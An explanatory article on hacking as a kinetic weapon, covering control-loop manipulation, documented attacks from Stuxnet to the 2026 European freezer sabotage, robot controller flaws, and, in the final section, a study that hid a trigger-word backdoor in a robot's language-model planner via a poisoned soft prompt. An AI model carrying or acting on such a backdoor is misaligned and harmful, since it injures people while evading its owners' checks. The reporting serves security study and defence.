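# Hacking as a kinetic weapon: attacks on automated factories, vehicles, robots and drones

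## What does it mean for hacking to become a kinetic weapon?

A cyber-physical system is a machine or plant in which software reads sensors and drives motors, valves or other moving parts. Factories, driverless cars, warehouse robots and drones are all examples. Anyone who gains control of the software gains some control of the moving parts, and may be able to produce a kinetic effect, which means injury, death or physical damage from any cause. The military uses "kinetic" to describe bullets, bombs and other physical force. Hacking can be called a kinetic weapon because an intruder who supplies only instructions can make a machine that someone else built and installed do the harm.

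Marin Ivezic, a security consultant, reserves the term "cyber-kinetic" for intrusions that cause damage, injury, death or environmental harm "solely through the exploitation of vulnerable information systems and processes". Most hacking doesn't do this, even when the target is a machine. In *Cyber-Kinetic Attacks*, Ivezic gives the example of someone who rigs a smart meter to lower an electricity bill. This attack on a cyber-physical system costs the utility money, but it doesn't hurt anyone or break anything. Read strictly, "solely" also excludes an operation in which one person hacks the cameras and another plants a bomb. That seems right, since the bomb causes the physical harm.

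### One control loop

Suppose a tank in a chemical plant has to stay at 80 °C. A thermometer in the tank (the sensor) measures the temperature. A controller, a small computer that turns sensor readings into commands, compares the reading with the target several times a second and calculates how far to open a steam valve. In plants, the controller is usually a programmable logic controller (PLC). A motor (the actuator) moves the valve, the steam warms the tank, the thermometer takes a new reading, and the cycle repeats. A separate safety system with its own thermometer cuts off the steam at 95 °C, no matter what the controller is doing.

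An intruder can enter this loop in three ways.

One way is to feed the controller false data. A typical controller keeps adjusting the valve until the reading equals the target. If T is the true temperature, m the reading and r the target, the loop settles where m = r. If an attacker makes every reading 10 degrees too low, then m = T − 10, and the loop settles at T = r + 10 even though every part of it is working as designed. With a target of 80 °C, the tank sits at 90 °C while the operator's screen shows a steady 80.

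An intruder can also alter the controller's logic by changing its target or program. The controller then issues harmful commands even though the readings it receives are correct.

The last is a stolen command. The intruder orders the valve open without tampering with the thermometer or the program, using either an operator's login or a network on which devices carry out any well-formed message without checking who sent it.

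The safety system limits the damage this attack can do. It does nothing at 90 °C, which is below its 95 °C limit. If the attacker shifts the readings by 20 degrees instead, the tank heats toward 100 °C, but when the second thermometer reaches 95 °C, the system shuts off the steam. The plant loses some production but is otherwise fine. An attacker who wants to rupture the tank therefore has to defeat the safety system too, while one who only wants to ruin a batch may not have to.

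Cars and robots run on the same loop, with more software in it. The World Economic Forum's *AI is interacting with the real world* describes a driverless car as a chain of perception, planning and actuation. Software handles every step, and an attacker can break in at any of them. Two of the article's examples resemble the attacks on the tank. In the first, the attacker feeds the car false data by marking a stop sign so that its vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign. In the second, the attacker inverts the controller's logic so that the car slows when it should accelerate. The second example is a thought experiment, but the article also reports that researchers have repeatedly shown remote access to braking, steering and acceleration to be feasible.

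The tank has an obvious safe state, which an operator can reach by turning off the steam and waiting. A car at highway speed can't be shut off as safely, and a drone above a street is even harder to shut off safely. The World Economic Forum recommends hardware-enforced limits and mechanical overrides that, like the second thermometer, work independently of the AI's decisions. This is good advice for anything a simple device can measure, such as speed or force. It is much less clear what simple device could detect that a car moving at a legal speed with working brakes is heading for the wrong place.

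### Operational technology, back ends and hijacking

Engineers call the computers and networks that run physical processes operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from the office computing that handles payroll and email. The usual reference is the *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency. It covers programmable systems that "interact with the physical environment" or manage devices that do, including building automation, transportation systems and the systems that control who gets through a door.

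Driverless cars and many newer robots have a layer that the tank lacked: a fleet back end, the central servers through which a maker or operator monitors, commands and updates many machines. An over-the-air update is new software sent remotely to machines already in use. A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows how quickly an operator can change a whole fleet. In a letter about Waymo cars that might drive into standing water, the US road safety regulator NHTSA (2026) recorded that the company had tightened the weather limits on its service and changed the vehicles' maps. All 3,791 affected vehicles had the interim update by April 20, eleven days before the date of Waymo's recall report. This is excellent for road safety, but it also means that anyone who can send such changes, with or without permission, can reach thousands of cars.

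Hijacking means making someone else's machine act on the attacker's commands or false data, rather than just disabling it. The overheated tank is an example, but a plant left idle because criminals encrypted its computers is not, even if the shutdown is expensive.

Strictly speaking, hacking involves getting into a computer or an account. Jamming and spoofing act on radio signals and don't require breaking in. Jamming drowns out a signal with noise, and spoofing sends a false signal that the receiver accepts as genuine. The distinction matters to engineers because a software patch doesn't stop a jammer, and a jammer has to be within radio range of its target, while an intruder can work from another continent.

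But the distinction matters less when the attack diverts a machine. If a false satellite signal shifts a drone's estimate of its position 200 meters to the east, the autopilot corrects by flying 200 meters to the west, much like the system with the doctored thermometer. The attacker has steered the drone without breaking into its computer, so this kind of spoofing counts as hijacking. Jamming usually only disables a drone, although one that loses its signal over a crowd could come down on people.

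### A ladder of effects

What an intruder does with access varies a great deal, and it helps to put the possibilities in order.

1. Watching. The intruder reads sensor values, camera pictures or plant drawings and changes nothing.
2. Stopping. The production line halts, the car refuses to start, the drone stays on the ground.
3. Damaging the machine itself. Commands push the equipment past what its parts can bear, as when the Stuxnet malware wrecked uranium centrifuges in Iran.
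4. Damaging what the machine makes or holds. The cooked batch in the tank belongs here. So does a hypothetical case from the World Economic Forum, a pharmacy warehouse whose reprogrammed picking robots put the wrong medicines into correctly labeled containers.
5. Turning the machine on people, or on a third party who has nothing to do with its owner.

The order roughly follows how much control the attacker needs, but it is a poor guide to how much harm results. Stopping a hospital's ventilators would kill people, while wrecking a pump might cost a few thousand dollars. The pharmacy case could hurt more people than any single runaway robot, even though every machine would appear to move correctly.

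Turning a machine on a third party also raises legal and political problems. Someone in one country could take over a cargo drone belonging to a company in a second country and fly it into a building in a third. Attribution means establishing who carried out an act, on whose orders and with what intent, but investigators who traced the serial numbers in the wreckage would be led to the company's country instead of the attacker's. The government of the country that was hit may reach the escalation threshold, the point at which a state answers an act with a graver kind of response, before the investigation is finished. Whether the crash is an armed attack, the legal category of force grave enough to permit self-defense, is a separate question.

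### Whose energy is it?

The energy of a moving object is half its mass times the square of its speed. A 2-tonne car at 30 m/s (108 km/h) has ½ × 2,000 × 30² = 900,000 joules. A kilogram of TNT releases about 4.2 million joules by the usual convention, so the car carries the energy of roughly 0.2 kg of TNT. A 35 kg humanoid robot walking briskly at 2 m/s has ½ × 35 × 2² = 70 joules, about as much as a bowling ball after a one-meter drop. The car has nearly 13,000 times as much energy as the robot, mostly because it moves faster.

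The attacker supplies only the commands, while the machine's owner supplies the energy that does the damage. Someone who wants to use a bomb has to obtain it, carry it to the target and avoid getting caught on the way. With a hijacked car, the owner has already charged the battery, brought two tonnes of metal up to speed and driven it within a few meters of other people. The attacker is also limited by where the owner has put the machine and what it can do, so a robot arm bolted to the floor inside a cage can hit only what is in the cage.

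The TNT figure measures the car's energy and doesn't predict the damage it would do. An explosive releases its energy within microseconds, as a blast in every direction. A car that hits a wall loses its energy along a single line, over perhaps a meter of crumpling metal and some 70 milliseconds, and its designers shaped the metal to absorb as much as possible. A small part of the car's 900 kilojoules is enough to kill a pedestrian. Throwing a 70 kg person forward at the car's own speed takes about 32 kilojoules, less than 4% of the total, and hardly anyone would survive it.

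The humanoid's 70 joules, by contrast, understates the danger, because it covers only the energy of a robot that bumps into something and stops. The robot's motors can keep pushing after contact, and it may be holding a pan of hot oil or standing at the top of a staircase. In the chemical plant, turning a valve takes very little energy, and almost all the danger comes from the heat, pressure or poison behind it.

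### How many machines are there?

Industrial robots are by far the largest group of these machines in professional use. The International Federation of Robotics reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that a record 5 million were in operation in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China. These figures don't measure how many robots an outsider could reach through a network.

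The figures for robots outside factories are less certain. IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026) puts 2025 sales of professional service robots at almost 250,000, including 117,500 for transport and logistics. The IFR based that total on a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale it up to the whole industry, so the true figure is presumably higher. Sales of consumer robots, mostly household machines, were 34.2 million.

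Counts of humanoids vary widely by source, but all are far below 5 million. The federation found about 7,000 sales in 2025, counting only full-size machines, taller than 140 cm, for commercial and professional use. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) reports more than 22,000 shipped in the first half of 2026, including small models such as Unitree's G1, which weighs about as much as the robot in the energy example. A rival firm, IDC, counted over 19,000 for China in the same six months, or 77.9% of the world total, according to TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). That implies around 24,400 worldwide, which is close to Counterpoint's figure.

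Few humanoids do ordinary work so far. More than 60% of the shipments that Counterpoint Research tracked went to entertainment, research and the production of training data, while 13% went to manufacturing and 5% to warehouses and logistics. In Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026), Susanne Bieller, secretary general of the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), said carmakers were still only testing humanoids, usually fewer than ten at a time. The IFR adds that most current uses are still specialized and often need a human to operate the robot remotely. That remote link could give attackers another way to send the robot commands. Forecasts of shipments for all of 2026 range from Counterpoint Research's 50,000 to the 90,000 that Reuters attributes to Bank of America.

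Driverless taxis are rarer still. A recall in June 2026 covered 3,871 of Waymo's driving systems, according to NHTSA (2026), so its fleet had at least that many vehicles. The market researcher Sacra estimates that Waymo had about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities in early November. Pony.ai, a Chinese operator, had 1,975 on June 30, according to AutoTechInsight's report on the company's second-quarter results. Together the two fleets have about 6,000 cars, and the world total is higher because other companies also run driverless taxis.

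Military drones are the hardest to count, because armies do not publish their stocks and use up small drones quickly. Purchases are the best public indication of their numbers. Ukraine's defense ministry said in March 2025 that it planned to buy about 4.5 million first-person-view drones (small aircraft that a pilot steers through an onboard camera) that year. That is nearly as many as the industrial robots in the world's factories, but most such drones fly only once, so the number in working order on any given day must be far lower.

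## What have cyberattacks physically damaged so far?

The known physical damage from hacking has been to centrifuges, a blast furnace and, in 2026, supermarket freezers, all of which are simpler equipment than robots and driverless cars. Official investigations support some of these cases, but the evidence for others is little more than a video from the attackers.

### Stuxnet and a German blast furnace

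Stuxnet, the malware that wrecked centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, is still the clearest case of hackers deliberately breaking machinery. The plant kept its control network off the internet, so the malware had to enter on removable drives or contractors' laptops. *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), by Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of Symantec, analyzed the program. It used four previously unknown flaws in Windows and did nothing unless it found a particular arrangement of controllers and motor drives. It then changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors for short periods, weeks apart, while the operators' screens showed normal values. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), by the engineer Ralph Langner, described an earlier version that raised the pressure inside the centrifuges and interfered with the system meant to protect them.

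In *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (2010), David Albright, Paul Brannan and Christina Walrond estimated from inspectors' counts that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a tenth of the total, in late 2009 or early 2010. Iran's president admitted in November 2010 that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges, so the damage is firmly established, but its extent is uncertain. Iran replaced the broken machines within months and kept enriching uranium.

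The German steel mill attack is much harder to assess. In its annual report for 2014, *Die Lage der IT-Sicherheit in Deutschland*, Germany's federal information security office, the BSI, described attackers who tricked staff with targeted emails and moved from the office network into the production network. Control components then failed more and more often, until the operators could no longer shut down a blast furnace in an orderly way. The BSI called the damage massive, but it named neither the mill nor the date and published no technical evidence. It is also unclear whether the attackers wanted to damage the furnace, since intruders in a control network can break things by accident.

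### Power cuts in Ukraine

On December 23, 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three Ukrainian distribution companies. Robert M. Lee, Michael Assante and Tim Conway reconstructed the attack in *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016). The attackers had entered the companies' networks months earlier by sending staff infected documents. They used stolen logins to take over the operators' control software and open circuit breakers. They also overwrote the software in devices that relayed commands to the substations, so that the operators couldn't close the breakers again remotely.

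Crews drove to the substations and restored power by hand within about six hours. The control systems took much longer to restore. Two months later, the US government's industrial security team reported that all three companies were still running under constraints.

A year later, on December 17, 2016, an attack on a single transmission substation near Kyiv cut roughly a fifth of the city's power for about an hour. This time the attackers had written software that sent commands to the breakers by itself. Joe Slowik of the industrial security company Dragos argued in a 2019 reassessment that they meant the blackout as a first step toward destroying equipment. The program also tried to disable protective relays, devices that disconnect a power line when conditions on it become dangerous. That attempt failed because of programming errors, but if it had worked, engineers rushing to restore power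 by hand could have damaged their own equipment. Slowik's reading of the code is persuasive, but unlike the outage, the plan to destroy equipment is not confirmed.

### An attack on a safety system

In 2017, attackers gained access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety system at a refinery in Saudi Arabia, and installed malware now known as Triton. The safety system is designed to shut the process down when something is wrong. FireEye, a security company that investigated the attack, reported that some of the safety controllers detected a mismatch in their own programs and shut the process down. The owner investigated the shutdown and found the intruders.

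A US indictment made public in 2022 charged an employee of a Russian government research institute over the Triton attack. According to the indictment, the attack caused two emergency shutdowns and was designed to let the safety system fail while appearing to work normally. Nothing exploded and nobody was hurt. The attack was an attempt to remove the protection against an explosion, and no public evidence shows that the attackers had a finished plan to cause one.

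### Steel in Iran, wind farms in Poland

On June 27, 2022, a group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said it had attacked three Iranian steel companies. It released what looked like security camera footage from one of them, Khuzestan Steel, showing workers leaving the area before a machine spilled molten steel and started a fire. The company stopped production, but its chief executive said it had foiled the attack and its production lines were undamaged. Both sides had reasons to misrepresent what happened. The footage makes a fire quite likely, but no independent investigator has published how the attackers got in or what they changed, and the cost and duration of any repairs are unknown.

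The Polish attack is much better documented. In its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), the national response team CERT Polska described coordinated intrusions on December 29, 2025, at more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer, and a heat and power plant that supplies almost half a million customers. At the farms, the attackers got in through internet-facing security devices that lacked a second login step. They corrupted or wiped the equipment that connected the sites to the grid operator, damaging some of it beyond repair. The operator could no longer monitor or control the farms remotely, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. At the heat and power plant, security software blocked the program meant to erase the computers.

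The confirmed physical damage in Poland is limited to some ruined electronics. The attackers also tried to cut off heat in the middle of winter but failed. CERT Polska linked their infrastructure to a group associated with Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security company ESET attributed the attack with medium confidence to a group in Russian military intelligence.

### Supermarket freezers at 50 °C

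The most widespread attack on record used the defrost function of refrigerators. Frost builds up on a refrigerator's cooling coil, so the controller periodically warms the coil, often with an electric heater, and then resumes cooling. On the night of October 11–12, 2026, attackers forced refrigerators at hundreds of French shops to defrost continuously, with a target temperature of 50 °C, according to an early account in Xinhua's *France : plusieurs centaines de supermarchés touchés par une cyberattaque* (2026). The heaters and controllers worked as designed, but the target was too hot for storing food.

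Most food probably never reached the 50 °C setting, but frozen food is ruined at far lower temperatures. Lazzaroni (2026) reported in *Intermarché et Super U* that the temperature had reached 50 °C in at least one shop, and warned against assuming the same of the others.

Early reports counted at least 300 Intermarché and Netto stores and nearly 100 Coopérative U stores. The official figure is now about 700 sites, according to France's Cyber Crisis Coordination Centre, which brings together the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the military and the intelligence services. Its findings appear in CERT-FR's *Activités cyber offensives menées par des acteurs iraniens liés au CGRI* (2026). The victims also included small butchers, a slaughterhouse and cooperative food plants. The centre linked the same attack to equipment at several small hydroelectric sites, where the effects were moderate.

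It also counted at least 15 fires, equivalent to about 2% of the 700 sites. A heater running for hours instead of minutes is an obvious possible cause, although a separate cut-out, like the one on the tank, should stop it from overheating. At some sites the cut-out was presumably missing or didn't work. There are no known deaths. The attack came on a Sunday night, when few shops would have had customers.

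Estimates of the losses differ by about a factor of ten. Xinhua's *French FM blames Iran's IRGC for supermarket cyberattack* (2026) cites an estimate of several million euros from the French broadcaster BFMTV. *The Cold Chain on Fire*, an analysis by the French security company Sekoia, reports that retail managers spoke of possibly tens of millions. Across 700 sites, €5 million would be about €7,000 per site, and €30 million about €43,000. The higher estimate includes lost business as well as spoiled food, which may explain much of the gap.

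The attacks on French supermarket freezers took little skill. In Global Times' *French supermarket cyberattacks highlights physical risks of hacking* (2026), China's Ministry of State Security said the attackers searched for refrigeration controllers that were reachable from the internet, bypassed the login through a security flaw, and sent commands that looked legitimate. The ministry had no obvious access to the French investigation, but its account fits ANSSI's finding of a flaw in software from the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. Stuxnet's developers had to know how one particular enrichment plant worked, whereas the supermarket attackers needed no specialist knowledge of refrigeration.

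### The second wave

A second wave three weeks later hit fewer shops but more countries. *Second wave of suspected cyberattacks hits supermarket freezers across Europe* (Martin, 2026) reported that freezers warmed up overnight from November 1 to 2 at more than 50 shops in Belgium, a "limited number" in Sweden and over a dozen in Ireland, Estonia, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. Sekoia later put the number of countries at around a dozen, and *What to know about 'unprecedented' cyberattacks on refrigerators in France* (ABC News, 2026) put the total at more than 100 establishments. A supermarket manager in southern Sweden said heat was blowing into the freezers and staff could not change the temperature.

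A shop's losses depended partly on how soon somebody noticed the attack. In *Cyberattacks sabotage French blood banks after supermarkets hit*, James (2026) describes a butcher in Athens whose refrigeration unit had been set to 150 °C. A technician needed about two hours to regain control, and the owner said the meat was fine.

The most alarming target that night was France's national blood service. Attackers changed the temperature setting on freezers at three of its sites from about −30 °C to 110 °C. The freezers held blood samples and frozen plasma for transfusions. According to James, a technician noticed the temperatures rising, and the health ministry reported no operational consequences. Staff did have to move some of the blood to other units. This counts as attempted damage. Without the technician, patients might have gone short of plasma. The attackers may not have known what was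 in the freezers, because an outside contractor, Coolworld, maintained them.

Restoring the old temperature setting does not always repair an attacked refrigeration unit. A Belgian installation company found about 20 affected units among the hundreds it manages, and told the news agency Belga that these needed physical modifications as well as new software. Danfoss and Copeland, whose equipment was also hit in Belgium, said after the French attack that the affected devices were mainly discontinued products that no longer received security updates. Martin found a reason for this in a Danfoss newsletter of October 2025. The company was ending support for its older products and cited European cybersecurity law, which would have required it to keep providing security updates if it continued that support. The EU's stricter rules on support periods take effect only in December 2027. *Russian hackers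 claim responsibility for attacks on European refrigeration systems* (Okunytė, 2026) reports that about 13,000 European refrigeration systems were still vulnerable in early November.

### Two sets of suspects

On November 9, France blamed Iran for the October attack. CERT-FR attributes it to Shahid Kaveh, a hacking unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, and Paris prosecutors obtained arrest warrants for three Iranians. The public evidence includes the use of Farsi and internet addresses linked to devices in Iran. An impostor could fake both, so accepting the French case mostly means trusting evidence that the intelligence services have not released. Iran's foreign ministry called the accusation "baseless and biased" and mocked a government "unable even to control refrigerator temperatures", ABC News reported.

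There is no such official finding for November. France's accusation doesn't cover the later attacks in other countries, according to ICTjournal's *Cyberattaques contre des systèmes frigorifiques* (2026). Two pro-Russian groups, NoName057(16) and Z-Pentest, did claim responsibility in a video, according to Sweden Herald's *Pro-Russian hacker groups claim responsibility for attacks on refrigeration systems across Europe* (2026). The Kremlin dismissed the idea of Russian responsibility as absurd, and a Danish government agency said it was too early to tell whether the groups had played a role.

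There are good reasons to doubt the claim. In *Did Russian Hacktivists Claim Freezer Cyber Attacks?*, the researcher Oleg Shakirov (2026) calls the claims "bullshit". He went through the groups' posts and found that they offered no evidence and took credit only after somebody else had suggested they were involved. Groups like these want attention, and taking credit for someone else's attack is an easy way to get it. Different attackers could also have carried out the waves, since anyone who followed the news in October knew which controllers to look for.

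### From defaced screens to changed settings

If France is right, the attack on the freezers was an escalation by Shahid Kaveh, a group previously known for vandalism. The group uses several false identities, and the best known is CyberAv3ngers. Under that name, it broke into controllers made by the Israeli company Unitronics in November 2023. Many of them were online with a default password or none. At a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, an anti-Israeli message appeared on the controller's screen, and staff switched to manual operation. The drinking water stayed safe. In western Ireland, an attack on the same kind of equipment left more than 150 households on a rural water scheme without water for two days.

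CERT-FR reports that in March and April 2026 the unit claimed a larger campaign against Israeli and American industrial equipment, including Israeli refrigeration systems. This is only a claim, but by October the French were cleaning up after real fires. The unit has also reportedly altered safety controls. That would be more serious than changing defrost settings, which are ordinary operating settings, because changing a safety limit removes protection that a plant may need months later. It is also harder to confirm, because the plant runs normally until it needs that protection.

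Small operators are easy targets for such attacks. In 2026 a small power plant in the UK was out of action for four days after a cyberattack, though the stoppage isn't evidence that equipment was damaged. Nozomi Networks' *The UK Power Plant Shutdown and the Small-Operator Gap* describes the attack as low-effort and preventable with a few basic defenses. Nozomi sells industrial security products, so it has a commercial interest in this advice, but its description fits the pattern at Aliquippa and in the supermarkets.

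### The cases side by side

The table leaves out the loss of power in Caracas in January 2026, which happened during a US military operation.

| Attack | Way in | What the attackers changed | Physical result | Recovery | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran, about 2009–2010 | Removable drives or contractors' laptops | Rotor speeds, operators' displays | About 1,000 centrifuges replaced | Months | Damage confirmed, number estimated |
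| German steel mill, reported 2014 | Targeted emails | Unknown; control components failed | Massive damage, in the BSI's words | Unknown | One official report, no details |
| Ukrainian grid, 2015 | Infected documents, stolen logins | Circuit breakers, substation devices | 225,000 customers without power | Hours; control systems over two months | Confirmed |
| Ukrainian grid, 2016 | Intrusion into the grid operator's network | Circuit breakers; protective relays attempted | A fifth of Kyiv's power lost | About an hour | Outage confirmed, destructive aim inferred |
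| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Engineers' workstation | Safety system | Two emergency shutdowns | No official figure | Confirmed; no damage |
| Iranian steelworks, 2022 | Unknown | Unknown | Production stopped; fire in attackers' video | Unknown | Stoppage confirmed, damage disputed |
| Unitronics controllers, 2023 | Default passwords or none | Screens and control programs | Irish households without water | Two days | Confirmed |
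| Polish energy sites, December 2025 | Internet-facing security devices | Grid communication equipment | Ruined electronics, no power cut | No overall figure | Confirmed; heat cutoff attempted |
| Small UK power plant, 2026 | A low-effort attack, per Nozomi Networks | No public detail | Plant shut down | Four days | Security company's account |
| French refrigeration, October 2026 | Flaw in controllers reachable online | Defrost settings | Spoiled food, at least 15 fires | No overall figure | Confirmed; Iran denies responsibility |
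| European refrigeration, November 2026 | Older controllers reachable online | Temperature settings | Spoiled food; blood supplies at risk | Two hours in one shop, longer elsewhere | Effects confirmed, authors unknown |

That makes eleven attacks in about seventeen years, four of them since December 2025. These counts are not a reliable basis for calculating a trend, because the list is incomplete, companies have good reason to call an attack a technical fault, and reporters now look for hacking when equipment fails. The list omits, for example, the January 2024 attack that cut the heating to some 600 apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, for two days, which Dragos described that July. Even so, a thorough list of publicly confirmed attacks that broke, burned or spoiled something would be short.

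### Deaths, repairs and skill

None of the eleven attacks is known to have killed anyone. The clearest case of injuries from a comparable attack is older and did not involve a state. In 2008, a 14-year-old in Łódź, Poland, converted a television remote control to switch tram tracks. Four trams derailed, injuring twelve people according to press reports.

Hacking has contributed to at least one death without anyone taking control of a machine. A London hospital trust said in 2025 that a patient had died unexpectedly during a ransomware attack on its blood testing provider, and that a long wait for a test result was one of the contributing factors. That patient should be included in a count of people killed by hacking, but the number killed by hijacked machines is still zero.

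Most of the effects were also short-lived. When power or water failed, it came back within hours or days, often because people could still go to the equipment and work it by hand. The exceptions are the damage to the centrifuges, the blast furnace (if the BSI's account is right) and the electronics in Poland. Shops can replace spoiled food within days.

More skilled attackers have not always done more damage. The Triton attackers wrote malware for a specialized safety controller and caused a shutdown, whereas the freezer attackers used a known kind of weakness and caused fires. The more expert teams could target a single refinery or enrichment plant, but the physical process at such a site is hard to understand from outside, and their mistakes often exposed them before they reached their goal. The freezer attackers hit whatever was online and relied on the number of targets. They could not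 have known which sites would burn, or possibly even that any would.

### Thirty years of warnings

The political scientist Thomas Rid argued in *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* (2012) that no cyberattack had met the usual tests of an act of war, which include being violent, and that the known cases were better understood as sabotage, espionage and subversion. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt had predicted cyberwar in *Cyberwar Is Coming!* (1993). Later in 2012, the US defense secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" in which attackers might derail trains loaded with lethal chemicals.

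Rid's skepticism has held up very well so far. Predictions that hacked infrastructure would have caused mass casualties by now were wrong. Even Russia, which had skilled hackers and a strong motive to use them in its full-scale war, is not known to have killed anyone by taking over a machine in Ukraine's power grid, though its missiles and bombs have killed many people.

The usual reply is that the past is a poor guide because so many more machines are now within reach. The freezers seem to support this, but only up to a point. Most of the affected controllers were discontinued models, so there can't have been a sudden boom in them. They had been sitting there for years. Attackers had already used Danfoss controllers against Russian supermarkets at the start of the 2022 invasion, and against 40 stores in Israel, according to the company's newsletter. What changed in October 2026 was that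 somebody attacked 700 sites in one night. That could reflect better tools or a greater willingness to do harm, and neither requires more machines. (Belgium's cybersecurity agency said it didn't know whether the November attackers had used AI.)

The reply is stronger for robots and vehicles, because their numbers are growing quickly. But neither appears in the table, so the record can't show how dangerous they would be if an attacker took control of them.

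The absence of deaths in the freezer attacks is also less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose each attacked site has the same small chance p of a fatal accident, independently of the others. The probability of no deaths at 800 sites, roughly the total for the two waves, is (1 − p)^800, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 0.37%. At that rate, an attack on all 13,000 vulnerable systems would kill nearly 50 people on average. The true figure may be close to zero, and real sites vary widely, but 800 attacked sites without a death can't rule out dozens of deaths in a larger attack. The calculation also assumes that the next attack would come at night, when the shops are closed.

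## How can factory robots and humanoids be taken over?

Almost everything known about hijacking robots comes from researchers who attacked their own machines. Surve, Shabtai and Elovici (2025), in *SoK*, drew on 89 studies of humanoid security and knew of no major public cyberattack on a humanoid. The researchers' attacks on their own robots are good evidence of what is possible in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence of how often such attacks would work in a factory or a hospital.

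An attacker can break into a robot's controller, manipulate the AI model that chooses its actions, or make a request that any user is allowed to make. The last method is hard to block partly because it requires no break-in.

### Breaking into the controller

A typical factory robot is an arm bolted to the floor, with a controller in a cabinet beside it and a handheld screen for programming the arm and checking its status. In *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (2017), Davide Quarta and colleagues at the Politecnico di Milano and the security company Trend Micro examined an arm made by ABB. They found flaws that let an intruder on the network take over the controller completely, and they worked out which attacks this would allow. ABB fixed the flaws, but the same kinds of attack apply to almost any robot arm.

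One attack alters the control parameters. Each joint runs on a loop like the one that heated the tank, and the parameters set how hard the motor reacts when the joint is out of position. Bad values make the arm overshoot, shake or wear out its gears, even though its program is unchanged.

Calibration is a subtler target. The controller stores a zero position for each joint. If an intruder shifts that value by a tenth of a degree, a tool one meter from the joint will be about 1.7 mm off target, while the controller reports that it is exactly in position. Someone watching the arm would see nothing wrong, but a misplaced weld can fail.

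The intruder can also change the program, so that the arm skips a weld or moves somewhere else. People are in most danger when the attack changes the robot's status on the screen. If the screen shows that the motors are off when they are on, a worker may walk up to the arm.

A humanoid can carry its radios within range of strangers, while a factory arm stays in one place on a network its owner controls. In September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth interface that owners use to connect robots from the Chinese company Unitree to Wi-Fi. According to IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the flaw gave an attacker complete control of two models of robot dog and two humanoids, including the G1. The researchers warned that an infected robot could find and infect others within Bluetooth range.

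Eleven months later, the researcher Olivier Laflamme published two more ways to take over the computer that moves Unitree's G1 EDU, a separate model from the ordinary G1. One attack starts from a nearby network and the other from Bluetooth range, according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026). In the Bluetooth attack, the robot accepted the first messages from any device, without pairing. The next step required a secret key specific to that robot. Unitree's cloud service gave the key to anyone with a valid Unitree account, without checking whether they owned the robot. With the key, Laflamme could reach the Wi-Fi setup code, where a programming error let him run his own software.

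Unitree added the missing ownership check in July 2026, before Laflamme published. Since then, an attacker must already have the robot's key or an account linked to that robot, which a former owner might have. According to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), Unitree released new robot software on September 1 that reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not checked it. Laflamme also showed one G1 passing the attack to another, but tested this with only two robots in one room, so it is not known whether the attack would spread through a warehouse.

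Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE, published three serious flaws in version 5.5.0 of the controller app for the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces and security teams use. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its control system without a login, watch its cameras, steer it, change its sensors and trigger its emergency stop. A modified app could join the real operator's session unnoticed. An attacker on the local network could also cut off the operator and stop them from regaining control. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., INCIBE's advisory lists no fix.

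These attacks require the intruder to be within radio range of the robot or already on its network, so a robot in a locked building is much better protected than one patrolling a fence. Attacks through a central server can come from any distance, as the July fix to Unitree's cloud service suggests.

### A trigger word in the robot's planner

Many newer robots use a large language model to turn a request into a list of actions. An attacker who can tamper with that model doesn't need to compromise the motors' controller, because the controller will execute harmful plans too.

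In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) hid a backdoor in such a planner. Robot developers often use a general model that runs on a central server and adapt it with a "soft prompt", a short block of numbers that is tuned on example tasks and sent to the model with each request. The attack corrupts only the soft prompt and leaves the central model unchanged. To do this, the attacker either supplies the example tasks or does the tuning.

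In most of their experiments, the researchers poisoned a tenth of the examples by adding a made-up trigger word to the request and replacing the correct plan with a harmful one. The tuning simultaneously trained the soft prompt to produce the correct plan for ordinary requests and the attacker's plan for requests with the trigger word. If the tuning succeeds, the soft prompt behaves normally until someone uses that word.

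The attack worked on all seven language models the team tried. With a trigger word in the request, the planners produced the harmful steps 97.3% to 100% of the time. Without one, they gave safe plans at least 99.4% of the time. The team also gave one planner ten different triggers, so that an attacker could vary them. When the team chose the triggers using methods from earlier studies, unrelated words set off the attack up to 71.6% of the time, which any owner would soon notice. Selecting the triggers mathematically cut this rate to 2.5%.

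The physical test used a robot arm on a wheeled base and a table with toy fruit, a toy knife and a toy hand. Someone asked the robot to serve an apple and added the trigger word. The robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up the knife and cut the toy hand.

The percentages count plans, whether or not a robot could carry them out. When the team ran ordinary plans from five of the compromised planners in a simulated home, the robot reached its goal only 45% to 71% of the time on average. A harmful plan could fail for the same reasons, such as a dropped knife. The models were also small by current standards, with at most 8 billion parameters. An attacker would also have to plant the backdoor and later get the trigger word into a request.

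The backdoor would still be hard to find. A company that inspected the central model would find nothing wrong, because the backdoor is in a small add-on that may have come from a contractor.

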